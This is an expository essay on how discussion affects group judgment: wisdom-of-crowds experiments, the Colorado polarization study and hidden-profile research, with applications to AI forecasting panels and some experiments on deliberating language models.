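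The preprint concludes that the method works better when people reason together. That may be right, but its tests compare individuals' errors, which people in a group can reduce just by converging. A fairer test would compare each group's answer with the average of four solo workers' answers. Without it, we can't tell how much of the extra gain came from shared reasoning and how much from pooling four estimates.

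### When conversation beats exchanging numbers

Earlier evidence on typed discussion also seemed encouraging. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, asked University of Pennsylvania students 16 questions of the kind used in Zurich. Groups of eight to ten saw a table of each other's first estimates and confidence ratings, chatted online for 90 seconds, and then answered again alone. The typical student's error fell significantly on 12 of the 16 questions, compared with none among students who answered twice without discussion.

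The least accurate members changed their answers most, as in the decentralized networks. But on every question, the groups' combined second estimates were less accurate than their best members' first estimates. Paying students for the group's accuracy instead of their own made no consistent difference. Unlike in Zurich, confidence didn't rise systematically. It rose on half the questions when students were paid individually and on only two when they were paid as a group.

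Most of these tests also concern individual error. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* and found that the group's mean estimate had improved in 55% of cases, which is not reliably better than chance.

They then compared conversation with exchanging numbers, using 4,000 people in online groups of 20. Each person answered a single question. Half the groups chatted for three minutes, while in the other half people spent the same time looking at each other's estimates and revising their own over several rounds. The mean became more accurate in 54% of the groups that talked and 45% of those that exchanged numbers. Neither figure was distinguishable from 50%, so this experiment didn't reproduce the earlier gain from exchanging numbers in decentralized networks.

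Conversation helped on some questions and hurt on others, depending on how many people's first answers were on the same side of the group's mean as the truth. Suppose five people say 50, 60, 70, 80 and 240, with a mean of 100. If the truth is 75, four of the five are on the right side of the mean, and whoever ends up with the most influence will probably pull the group's estimate in the right direction. If the truth is 130, only the person who said 240 is on the right side, and a randomly chosen leader will probably make the group's estimate worse.

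In the experiment, conversation improved the mean in 69% of groups where most people were on the same side as the truth, and in 40% of groups where most were on the other side. The majority's position made little difference in groups that exchanged numbers. Conversation looks better than exchanging numbers in the first case and worse in the second, although the evidence for both differences was weak (p = 0.06 and p = 0.82). An organiser can't use this pattern to choose between the two methods in advance, because that would require knowing where the truth lies.

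To explain their results, Becker and colleagues propose that conversation centralizes influence because some people talk more than others. Groups were significantly more likely to improve if their most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth. But correlations between talkativeness and accuracy were close to zero. Message counts are a crude measure of influence, and the more specific test of whether unequal participation strengthened the effect was inconclusive.

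This is less at odds with the Buenos Aires result than it seems, because a single group there also gained little that the researchers could measure. If the most influential member of each group pulls it in a random direction, averaging several independent groups will cancel much of the resulting error, but that alone would only return the average to where it was before discussion. To do better than 1,400 separate answers, the groups must also have moved towards the truth on average, as one would expect if good arguments persuade people more often than bad ones. Five people with a minute to agree may also argue more usefully than 20 strangers typing at once, though no experiment here tests that directly. Discussion can also help larger groups. In another experiment, with 1,958 people in 33 groups of between 22 and 212, it consistently improved individual answers and often improved the crowd's.

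The paper *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* reaches a similarly mixed conclusion from a mathematical model of groups that talk before taking a majority vote. Discussion usually helps in the model, because people learn of evidence they lacked and can combine complementary pieces. In four types of case, discussion makes the majority less reliable, always because it adds to the excess weight the group already gives to evidence that many members had before talking.

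### Language models in the same experiment

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put language models through the same stages as the human groups. Each group had three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In one task, the models estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar from a photograph, first separately and then after a chat in which they tried to agree. The agreed answers had about 16% less squared error, on a logarithmic scale, than the averages of the three initial answers. Showing the models each other's numbers without a chat also reduced the error, but by less.

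When a group consisted of three copies of the same model, talking produced no measurable gain. Researchers can't run this test on people, because they can't copy a person. The result suggests that discussion helps by combining different errors or knowledge, and that another round of reasoning isn't enough. Yet Google's model, the best at the jar task, was more accurate on its own than the mixed groups. Anthropic's model, the best at judging which papers a conference had accepted, also beat the mixed groups at that task. Knowing beforehand which member to trust would have been more useful than discussion, but the best member changed from task to task.

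The models also forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. The average of four groups' forecasts was more accurate than the average of 12 separate ones, and scored better on 31 of the 44. It was also statistically indistinguishable from a prediction market's prices, even though the models had no news from the months before the tournament. Google's model alone did better still. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also found a gain from discussion in a test of AI monitoring. They used only small models, so larger ones might behave differently.

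Groups of models are a poor guide to how people behave in a meeting. The models had no reputations or careers at stake, and they reached agreement in 167 of 168 groups on the jar task. Specialists who have publicly defended opposite views of AI are unlikely to agree so readily. The results show that exchanging reasons can improve estimates without human social motives, but not how often those motives spoil the exchange.

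*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models as judges of a debate. Two copies of a stronger model argued for opposite answers to a question about science or technology, and a judge chose between them. Such debates are a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The study included 507 people, and the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers who began with correct and mistaken beliefs about the general topic.

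People chose the right answer 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% afterwards, which is not far above chance with two answers to choose from. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which argued for only one answer, didn't help. The results for models were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could have been due to chance. Because the models started at 85% and the people at 41%, the models had less to gain and more to lose from hearing both sides, so these figures don't clearly show how human and machine judgment differ.

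When the researchers combined several people's choices about the same debate in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. When the judges were models, no way of combining them significantly improved accuracy, including letting them deliberate. The jar and football results may therefore not generalise, even to other groups of models. The judges in this experiment also responded to arguments prepared for them, whereas members of a forecasting panel have to produce their own.

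### From staircases to AI forecasts

Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, on which people can easily judge whether a group's answer is right. Anyone who has used a staircase can correct someone who proposes five steps per floor. A panel discussing when AI systems will be able to run a company has no such shared experience to check its estimates against. The follow-up on future events shows that discussion can help before an answer exists, but the researchers could later score its predictions, and most long-range AI forecasts can't be scored yet.

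Decomposition is also harder to apply. Nobody in the Obelisk group disputed that the number of steps equals the number of floors times the steps per floor, but there is no equally obvious formula for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. Suppose a panel lists five things that would all have to happen and gives each a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying them gives 33%. If discussion raises each probability by ten points, the result becomes 59%, and if it lowers each by ten points, 17%. Small differences about each part could therefore leave the panel widely divided about the result.

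The list of steps may also be wrong. The product will be too low if a catastrophe could happen without one of the five steps, however carefully the panel estimates each number. It will also be too low if the panel treats the steps as unrelated when one makes the next much more likely. People who think AI is dangerous and people who don't may disagree mainly about which steps belong on the list. If so, asking each side to write its own list would at least reveal the disagreement, which filling in someone else's list would hide.

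Experts on AI could copy the arrangement of the groups more easily than the method of reasoning. An organiser with forty specialists could divide them into eight groups of five, ask each group to make its own list of steps, and keep the groups apart until they had finished. Keeping them apart would stop one group's bad argument from spreading to the other seven. It would not correct an error that all forty had already picked up from the same papers, and the discussions might make them more certain of it. The organiser should also collect each person's private answer after discussion, because in Buenos Aires the averages of these answers were generally more accurate than the averages of the groups' agreed answers.

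## Discussion among the like-minded: the Colorado deliberation experiment

Unlike the strangers who discussed staircases in Buenos Aires, members of AI panels often have a shared position to defend, because organisers tend to recruit from one profession, one institute or one circle of people who read each other's work. When people who already lean the same way talk, their average usually moves further in that direction, an effect psychologists call group polarization.

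Polarization is different from convergence. Suppose four people rate a proposed treaty 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral. If they all end up at 7.5, they have converged, but they have not polarized, because their average has not moved. If they end up at 7, 8, 9 and 10, they have polarized, even though they disagree with each other as much as before. Newspapers usually use "polarization" to mean that two camps are moving apart. Camps that lean opposite ways will move apart if each one polarizes, but two groups that both favour the treaty can polarize without the gap between them growing.

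### From risky shifts to polarization

Early research on conformity suggested that groups pull people towards the middle. In 1936 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif had people call out how far a point of light in a dark room seemed to move, and their judgments drifted towards a moderate common figure. But in his 1961 master's thesis, James Stoner found that discussion moved groups towards risk. He asked management students to advise imaginary people choosing between a safe option and a riskier, more attractive one, such as an engineer thinking of leaving a secure job for a new company. The students gave the lowest odds of success at which they would recommend the risk. After discussion, groups accepted lower odds than their members had alone.

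Researchers originally called this the risky shift. Later work showed that groups don't always become riskier, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*. On some dilemmas, where people were cautious to begin with, discussion made them more cautious.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed in 1969 that the effect wasn't specific to risk. French secondary-school students who discussed Charles de Gaulle, whom they liked, came to like him more, and those who discussed Americans, whom they didn't much like, became more critical. According to EBSCO's summary, Moscovici and Zavalloni found that polarization is likely when a subject matters to people personally. *Group Decision Making*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, instead attributes the contrast with Sherif's result to the fact that his participants never discussed anything. The Zurich students had no discussion and little stake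 in the length of the Italian border, so either explanation would fit the finding that they converged rather than polarized.

Stoner's students reported the odds they would accept rather than their estimates of the odds, and a group can become more willing to gamble without changing its estimates. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* is more relevant to forecasting. It summarises eleven experiments, most of them in West Germany, on accepting risk, estimating probabilities and taking positions in negotiations. Almost all found polarization.

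### Boulder and Colorado Springs

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on like-minded groups, held in Colorado in 2005. The researchers recruited 63 citizens from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They screened people to check that their politics fitted their city's reputation, then formed ten groups, usually of six, each from one city.

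The groups discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Everyone first recorded their opinion anonymously. The group then talked for about fifteen minutes and tried to agree on a verdict. Afterwards, everyone recorded their opinion anonymously again.

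On all three issues, people from Boulder became more liberal after discussion and people from Colorado Springs became more conservative. The change was clearest on global warming. Many of the conservatives were neutral about a treaty before they talked and firmly against it afterwards. Most of the liberals had favoured one from the start, so they had less room to move. Disagreement within the groups shrank, while the gap between the two cities grew.

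*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even the anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike, so the change can't be explained entirely by people going along with a verdict they didn't believe. But people gave those opinions just after trying to reach a verdict together, and some may have wanted to be consistent with what they had said aloud. The experiment can't show how long the change lasted.

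The experiment also had no mixed groups, so its ten like-minded groups can show that such groups polarize, but not how differently a group with three people from each city would have behaved.

Above all, the experiment measured attitudes rather than accuracy. We can't calculate the squared error of an opinion about civil unions, and people may have had good reasons for changing their minds. The result would be more worrying if the questions had been factual. When two groups move in opposite directions on a question with a single right answer, at least one of them must be moving away from it, and both are if the answer lies between them.

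### A lopsided pool of arguments

One explanation of polarization is that members of a like-minded group know mostly arguments for their own side. Each member knows only some of those arguments, so discussion gives everyone more reasons for what they already believed.

This can happen even if everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose a panel is estimating the probability that AI systems will be able to do most office work by 2035, and everyone starts from even odds. There are ten good, independent arguments. Five each double the odds (for example, investment is growing quickly), and five each halve them (for example, current systems make too many mistakes on long tasks). Somebody who knew all ten would say 50%.

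Now suppose a panel has six sceptics. Each knows three of the five arguments for a lower number, and they all know the same single argument for a higher number. Halving the odds three times and doubling them once gives odds of 1 to 4, so each sceptic says 20%. They have read different things, and between them they know all five arguments for a lower number. After they talk, each knows all five, but still only one argument for a higher number. The odds are now 1 to 16, and everyone says 6%.

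| Panel | Each member's forecast before | Arguments known after discussion | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sceptics | 20% | 5 for lower, 1 for higher | 6% |
| Six enthusiasts | 80% | 5 for higher, 1 for lower | 94% |
| Three of each | 20% or 80% (mean 50%) | All 10 | 50% |

The sceptics have polarized without converging, since they already agreed. They have taken in new information that all points one way because the group contained only sceptics. Nobody has shown off, given in to pressure or counted an argument twice. If 50% is the right forecast, discussion has worsened their expected Brier score from 0.34 to 0.44. The gap between sceptics and enthusiasts has grown from 60 points to 88, whereas discussion in a mixed panel of three sceptics and three enthusiasts would have closed it.

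### Comparison with other members

The other explanation is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group, and many like to think they hold the view the group admires at least as firmly as the average member. Someone who takes pride in being hard to impress may say 20%, expecting everyone else to say 35%. When they learn that the others also said 20%, they move to 15% to remain unusually sceptical. If several people do this, the average falls even though nobody has given a reason to lower it.

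The two explanations predict the same thing in an ordinary like-minded group, and psychologists argued about them throughout the 1970s. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments alone are enough to explain the shift. It responds to Sanders and Baron, who proposed in 1977 that social comparison motivates the shift and arguments make it easier.

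*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* separates these two explanations by splitting a group evenly between two opposing sides. If people mainly compare themselves with others on their own side, each side should become more extreme and the gap should widen. If they mainly respond to arguments, the gap should narrow, because each side hears reasons it hadn't considered. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the gap narrowed greatly. The whole group also polarized in the ordinary way, but this effect was small in comparison.

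The sides came together less on popular topics. The argument account predicts this, because people have already heard most of the arguments on those topics, and an argument they have heard before can't change their minds in the same way again.

These results count against comparison as the main cause, but they don't rule it out. People in a divided group may compare themselves with everyone in the room and move to the middle to avoid conflict. In other experiments, people shifted somewhat after learning only what others thought, without hearing their reasons. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the research in 1986 and concluded that both processes occur and that arguments usually have the larger effect. The eleven experiments from West Germany also supported the argument account somewhat more.

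Repeatedly stating an opinion may also make it more extreme. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reports two studies that support this. If the finding is right, a long meeting could make a panel's views more extreme even after the panel has run out of new arguments.

Sometimes one side's arguments are easier to make. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members in all, and found that a jury's award was systematically higher than the amount its median juror had favoured beforehand. They attribute this to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which people arguing for more money had an advantage over people arguing for less. Part of the rise could instead come from averaging. A few jurors who favour enormous awards pull the mean above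 the median, so a jury that compromised on its mean would also exceed its median. Still, a panel on AI might have a similar asymmetry, because it is easier to add one more way that a powerful system could cause harm than to show that no such way exists.

### Groups that didn't become more extreme

Discussing politics doesn't always polarize people, even in like-minded groups. The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Organizers recruit a random sample of citizens and send them briefing materials that advocates on different sides have checked for balance. Participants spend a day or more in small groups with trained moderators and question experts who disagree with each other. They fill in confidential questionnaires before and after, and nobody asks them to reach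 a verdict.

Robert Luskin, Fishkin and their colleagues looked for polarization in the small groups of 21 such polls. They found no strong or routine polarization, and if anything a slight movement towards the middle. The participants discussed contested political questions face to face, much as people did in Colorado, so conversation about politics isn't enough to make a group more extreme. But the polls differ from the Colorado experiment in their membership, materials, moderators and lack of a verdict, and comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

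Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, present a more direct challenge, because their groups were as politically uniform as those in Colorado. In two online experiments with 2,240 people, they grouped Republicans and Democrats separately and asked factual questions that tend to divide the parties, such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama. People answered, saw the average answer of others from their party, and could then revise their own.

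In the decentralized networks described earlier, the average improved most when less accurate people revised more. Partisans with the most distorted beliefs may be the least willing to listen, so there was good reason to expect discussion among them to go badly.

The partisans' beliefs still became more accurate. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) reports that individual accuracy improved by 35% and that people's beliefs also became more similar to those of the other party, although they had no contact with it. Sloat's *Polarizing Echo Chambers Had an Unexpected Effect on Political Misinformation* reports that accuracy improved even when the researchers worded questions to provoke partisan feeling.

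The 35% is a figure for individuals, whose error falls more easily than the group's whenever people converge. Something similar applies to the distance between the parties. If we pick one Democrat and one Republican at random, the expected squared distance between their answers is

(difference between the party means)² + diversity among Democrats + diversity among Republicans

The last two terms shrink when each party converges, so a typical Democrat and a typical Republican can become more similar even if the party averages don't move. Still, the result is the opposite of what happened in Colorado, where the two cities' averages moved apart.

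### Why the results differ

One difference is whether people exchanged estimates or arguments. Someone who moves towards the average of a group's estimates stays within their original range. If six sceptics all say 20%, seeing each other's numbers gives them no reason to change their estimates, but discussing their arguments can bring them down to 6%. Pooling arguments can take a group beyond its most extreme member's initial view, which is the main advantage of discussion and, in a like-minded group, the main danger.

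But the way people communicated can't be the whole explanation. Becker and colleagues compared typed conversation with exchanging numerical estimates on non-political questions, and neither reliably moved the average towards or away from the truth.

The kind of question probably matters too. Unemployment figures have a right answer, and Becker stresses that the partisans were motivated to be accurate and that a group trying to stir up controversy might behave differently. In Colorado, people were asked what they favoured, so a strong opinion couldn't turn out to be wrong. They were also sitting with people from their own city and trying to agree, which gives social comparison and the wish to belong more influence than seeing a number on a screen does.

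Wanting to be accurate doesn't fully protect a group from polarizing, though. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated agents who cared only about being right but couldn't be sure how reliable their sources were, and the agents still polarized. Communicating in a network and using a common strategy to judge a source's accuracy both contributed. Each made the other's effect worse, and the harm from communication grew with the size of the network. Because the agents were simulated, the result shows that polarization can arise without partisan motives, but not how often it does.

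### What to expect from panels on AI

Forecasters on an AI panel resemble the participants in both experiments in some ways. They estimate probabilities, as the partisans estimated facts, but nobody will score most of their answers for years. They usually exchange arguments, and many have built a career or a reputation on one view. A panel from a single discipline or with a single outlook would therefore probably move further in the direction it already leans. Economists who expect slow change would probably come to expect even slower change, and safety researchers who think a catastrophe is fairly likely would probably come to think it more likely.

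To test this, researchers have to decide what counts as leaning one way. An attitude scale has a neutral point, but a probability scale often has no obvious one. Suppose a panel's average probability for an AI catastrophe this century is 15%. That is well below 50%, but the members may know that most people they meet would say 1%, and may see themselves as the worried ones. Both explanations of polarization then predict that the average will rise, because the members mostly know reasons to worry and admire people who take the danger seriously. Researchers should write down the expected direction before the discussion starts, because otherwise they can describe almost any movement as polarization.

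A mixed panel as a whole shouldn't move towards either extreme, and its members should come closer together if each side hears arguments that are new to it. But specialists who have argued about AI for ten years know the other side's case well, so they may hear little that is new, and the undergraduates came together least on the topics that people had already discussed most. The 2022 persuasion tournament, in which people with very different views of the risks debated for months, is a chance to see what happened within each camp.

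People may also discount what the other side says once they know who is speaking. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, found that people sought help with a non-political task from those who shared their politics, even when others were better at it. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends*, note that some earlier attempts to bring the two parties together had made bias worse. In their own experiment, Democrats and Republicans learned from each other's readings of a climate graph, but reminders of party, such as party logos on the screen, undermined the benefit. An organiser could avoid such reminders by circulating forecasts and written arguments without names, though in a small field people may still recognise each other's arguments.

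When only a like-minded panel is available, its members may still benefit from some discussion. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) models agents who update their beliefs ideally, and finds that moderate communication can greatly improve those beliefs even when the agents talk mostly to others like themselves. The more they favor similar agents, however, the less communication the group can safely handle. The model gives no figure for how many hours of discussion would be moderate for a panel of economists.

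A panel that becomes more extreme may also be right. If the sceptics' six pooled arguments were the only good ones, 6% would be the correct forecast, and discussion would have lowered their expected Brier score from about 0.075 to 0.055. They would have been too cautious before they talked, like the three experts who each held separate evidence about a failing company. But their discussion would sound the same if there were four more arguments that nobody in the room knew.

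Before the discussion, an organiser can ask each member to list the evidence behind their forecast, which would show whether members hold separate findings or have all read the same two papers. The lists can't show what the whole panel has missed, so the organiser should also ask somebody who disagrees with the panel for the best opposing arguments, and then see whether the forecast moves back.

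## Facts that only one member knows: the hidden-profile experiments

Experiments on hidden profiles show that groups often fail to bring out their members' evidence in discussion, so an organiser may need to ask members to list it. In a hidden profile, each member's own facts point to the wrong answer, and only the pooled facts point to the right one. This is harder than the case of the three experts on the failing company, who each said 25% when their joint evidence supported 75%, but had all moved in the right direction.

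*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the hidden-profile design. People read about three candidates for political office and then met in groups of four to choose one. Each candidate had 16 relevant characteristics, but each person read only 10 of them.

Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, later rebuilt the experiment and described how it divides the facts among members. The best candidate has eight good points and four bad ones. Every member sees all four bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. A rival has four good points and four bad ones, and every member sees all the good points but only one of the bad. The rival therefore looks better to every member, although the best candidate has twice as many good points and the same number of bad ones.

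Before discussion, 67% of participants in the original experiment preferred the rival and 25% preferred the best candidate. When everyone had all the facts, groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When the facts were scattered, groups tended to choose the candidate most members had initially preferred.

A smaller example with three members and two candidates makes the structure easier to see. Each fact counts equally.

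| | Facts favouring A | Facts favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2 |
| Member 2 | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b3 |
| Member 3 | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b4 |
| **Everyone's facts together** | **a1, a2, a3** | **b1, b2, b3, b4** |

Each of the three members knows three facts for A and two for B, so each would vote for A. Together they know three facts for A and four for B.

### Why shared facts come up more often

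Stasser and Titus explained the failure with a sampling model. Suppose each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. The fact stays out of the discussion only if all n people who know it keep quiet, so

chance that a fact comes up = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member of a three-person group independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. This gap appears even if nobody hides anything or prefers familiar facts. If three more people join who know only the shared facts, each shared fact comes up 88% of the time, while a fact that only one member knows still comes up 30% of the time.

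Nobody learns anything from most of this talk, because everyone already knows the shared facts. Member 1 starts with three facts for A and two for B, and will prefer B only after hearing both b3 and b4. If people mention 30% of what they know (p = 0.3), the chance that Member 1 hears both is 9%. If they mentioned 80%, it would be 64%.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same pattern in real discussions. Groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about the facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

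### Preferences, doubts and faulty memories

The sampling model leaves out the preferences that people usually bring to a discussion. People remember more of the facts that support their preference, and they may be reluctant to mention something that seems to contradict the rest of the group. If the three members in the table begin by saying whom they prefer, they will find that they all agree and may stop before anyone mentions b2.

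People may also give less weight to a fact that nobody else can confirm. When someone mentions a1, two others can say they read it too, but when member 1 mentions b2, the others have only member 1's word for it. Stewart and Stasser proposed this explanation in 1995. Lightle and his co-authors point out that the group may think it quite reasonable to be wary of such a fact.

Lightle and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation. In most of these experiments, people have to hand back their information sheets before the discussion, and they misremember what was on them. To isolate this problem, the researchers removed any disagreement about what made a candidate good by paying students a dollar for each of the chosen candidate's good points and taking away 50 cents for each bad one.

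Groups that could take their sheets into the meeting chose the best candidate all 12 times. Groups that had to rely on memory did so in 2 of 18 attempts, which is worse than guessing. The students had remembered about a third of their facts. They would have needed to remember 58%, and share all of it, to have an even chance of success.

The researchers then cut the number of characteristics from 16 to seven, and students correctly remembered 85% of what they had read. The researchers calculated that groups sharing everything they remembered without error would have chosen the best candidate 78% of the time. The real groups did so 35% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Discussion still helped a great deal, because only 5% of individual choices beforehand were for the best candidate.

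The students don't seem to have kept facts to themselves. Each group filled in a checklist, and 60% of the checklists were complete. In 93% of cases, the group chose the candidate who scored highest, or tied for highest, on its list. But some entries were wrong, because students had misremembered 13% of their facts, for example by recalling a bad point as a good one. Groups corrected 124 of the 141 mistakes about shared facts, which other members had also read, but nobody could correct a mistake about a fact that only one person had read. Since the shared facts favoured the inferior candidate, correcting only those mistakes favoured that candidate too.

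Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded 67% of the time instead of 35% if they had corrected private mistakes as often as shared ones. Students were worst at remembering bad points about the candidate they preferred, but removing that bias would have raised the success rate to 40.5% at most.

Specialists can bring their notes to a meeting, so forgetting should matter less to them. But if only one panellist has seen the results of an unpublished test of an AI system, the others can't tell whether that person has misread the results.

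### How large the effects are

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies, with about 4,800 groups in total. In hidden-profile tasks, groups spent far more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones. The correlation was 0.69, where zero would mean equal time, and the paper converts this to a difference of 1.38 standard deviations. Long-range AI forecasts most resemble tasks with no demonstrably correct answer. The imbalance was even larger in those tasks (a correlation of 0.86), but only four studies used them.

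Teams that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42. Sharing facts that only some members knew correlated more strongly with performance (0.50) than talking openly in general did (0.32). These figures probably overstate how much sharing improves results. The correlation was 0.51 when researchers relied on someone's rating of the team, but 0.21 when they used objective measures such as profits or scores in a simulation. People who see a team talking freely may rate it more highly for that reason.

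Teams also shared more information when their members were similar (0.22) and when more of them could have found the answer alone (0.52). This is the opposite of what would help most, since teams whose members have different training gain more from sharing.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod published another meta-analysis in 2012, covering only hidden-profile studies. According to *Consilience* (2026), a paper on getting AI systems to pool information, they too found that groups discussed shared facts substantially more than unshared ones. When members held different facts, groups were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than when everyone had all the facts.

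*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which groups of people worked on three hidden-profile problems. People chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the gap in accuracy between people who began with only some of the facts and people who had them all.

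In one of the problems, the group has to decide where to go in an emergency. Everyone knows that a bridge leads to one town, a tunnel leads to another, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. One member also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, so a member who knows only one of them has little reason to mention it.

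### Getting the facts into the open

One remedy is to tell the group which members know about which topics. The others can then ask the right person, and they have more reason to believe an answer that nobody else can confirm. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, drawing on a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, lists this among the conditions that help. Groups also share more of their separate facts when members disagree, and members mention more of what only they know if they were asked to recall relevant facts before the meeting.

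People who already know each other may need less help pooling their information. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups to identify the culprit in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When members had different clues, the groups that did best were those in which all the members knew each other, or two did and the third was a stranger. They concluded that the strangers had combined their opinions, whereas the familiar groups had pooled their information. A panel of specialists who have never met may therefore need a more structured discussion than colleagues do.

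Groups tend to share more information when their discussions are more structured. The correlation was 0.41 in the studies that Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined. "Structure" in these studies ranged from an instruction to share information to a fixed format that gives everyone a turn. But a procedure can increase sharing without correcting the imbalance between shared and unshared facts. *Information sampling and group decision making*, by Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, compared ordinary discussion with a procedure in which members acted as advocates. The advocates brought up more unshared facts, but also more shared ones.

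Li, Naito and Shirado tested several remedies on groups of four language models. When each model had to state everything it knew in its first message, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 rose from 4% to 93% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17% to 98%. The models could evidently use the facts once they had them, but they didn't bring them up on their own. Telling GPT-4.1 to share all its information was less effective, and its accuracy reached only 47% in a separate test on three problems.

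A devil's advocate can break up a premature agreement, but can also disrupt a discussion that is already working. Making one of four copies of GPT-4.1 argue against the others raised accuracy from 23% to 49%, but making two of them do so raised it only to 34%. Among copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single dissenter cut accuracy from 89% to 31%.

The models did better when they postponed the decision. For two rounds, each model gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, and the models summarised the evidence and voted only afterwards. Accuracy rose from under 20% to between 73% and 80% in all three models tested, though nobody had told them that their facts differed. These are 2025 models and the test used only 18 problems, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the change. The procedure is also easy to try with people, who can write down their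 facts before anyone mentions a forecast.

None of these remedies addresses the mistakes that Lightle and colleagues found. An expert who confidently reports a misread result will mislead the group more if everyone recognises their expertise. Lightle and colleagues recommend duplicating some effort so that at least two people know each important fact. A panel could do this by having a second member read the source behind any claim that would change the forecast.

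### When discussion gives one fact too many votes

*Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, models three errors that discussion has to correct. A vote without discussion can count a widely known fact once for every person who knows it, give well-informed people no more weight than others, or miss facts that matter only in combination, such as the river level and the dam.

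In the table of candidates, a vote before discussion counts each of the shared facts three times and b2, b3 and b4 once each. If the members mention all seven facts in discussion, each of them counts every fact once and votes for B. If they mention only some of the facts, the overcounting can get worse.

Suppose five people are voting on whether a company will fail, and four equally strong facts bear on the question. Two people know the same piece of bad news, and the other three each know a different piece of good news. They vote three to two that the company will survive, which is what the evidence supports. They then discuss the question, and each person mentions what they know with probability 0.3. The bad news has a 51% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for each piece of good news. If only the bad news comes up, the three people with good news now have one fact on each side and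 abstain, so the group votes two to zero that the company will fail. This happens because all five people now know the bad news, while each piece of good news is still known to only one.

Overcounting of this kind explains the four harmful cases in Dietrich and Spiekermann's model. They recommend discussion in which people share a substantial amount of evidence and no piece of it gets special treatment, but they don't require everyone to have an equal say. In the example, one optimist could do most of the talking if that person also collected and passed on the other optimists' news.

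Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, show how the wrong facts can spread even when everyone is honest. In their model, people learn a random selection of the available facts and vote for the option that more of their facts support. Anyone who disagrees with the majority then reveals all their facts for their own side, hoping to correct an apparent mistake, while members of the majority stay silent because they see nothing to correct. Everyone updates and votes again, and this repeats until nobody has anything more to reveal.

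Suppose there are 100 facts, of which 60 favour the better option, and each person knows the same odd number of them. In a very large group, the first vote will almost certainly be right. The minority will then reveal all 40 facts for the worse option, since its members almost certainly know them all between them. The outcome then depends on how much each person knew at the start.

| Facts each person knew at first | What happens after the minority speaks |
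|---|---|
| Fewer than 40 | Everyone switches to the worse option and discussion ends |
| 41 to about 65 | Most people switch, but the remaining supporters of the better option reveal their 60 facts and win everyone back |
| More than about 68 | The majority keeps to the better option |

In the first case, no member can know more than 39 facts for the better option, so the 40 for the other option outweigh them. The group discusses the options and unanimously agrees on the wrong answer. Nobody mentions the 60 facts for the better option because the members who knew them were in the majority when they could have shared them. The group would have done better to vote without discussion.

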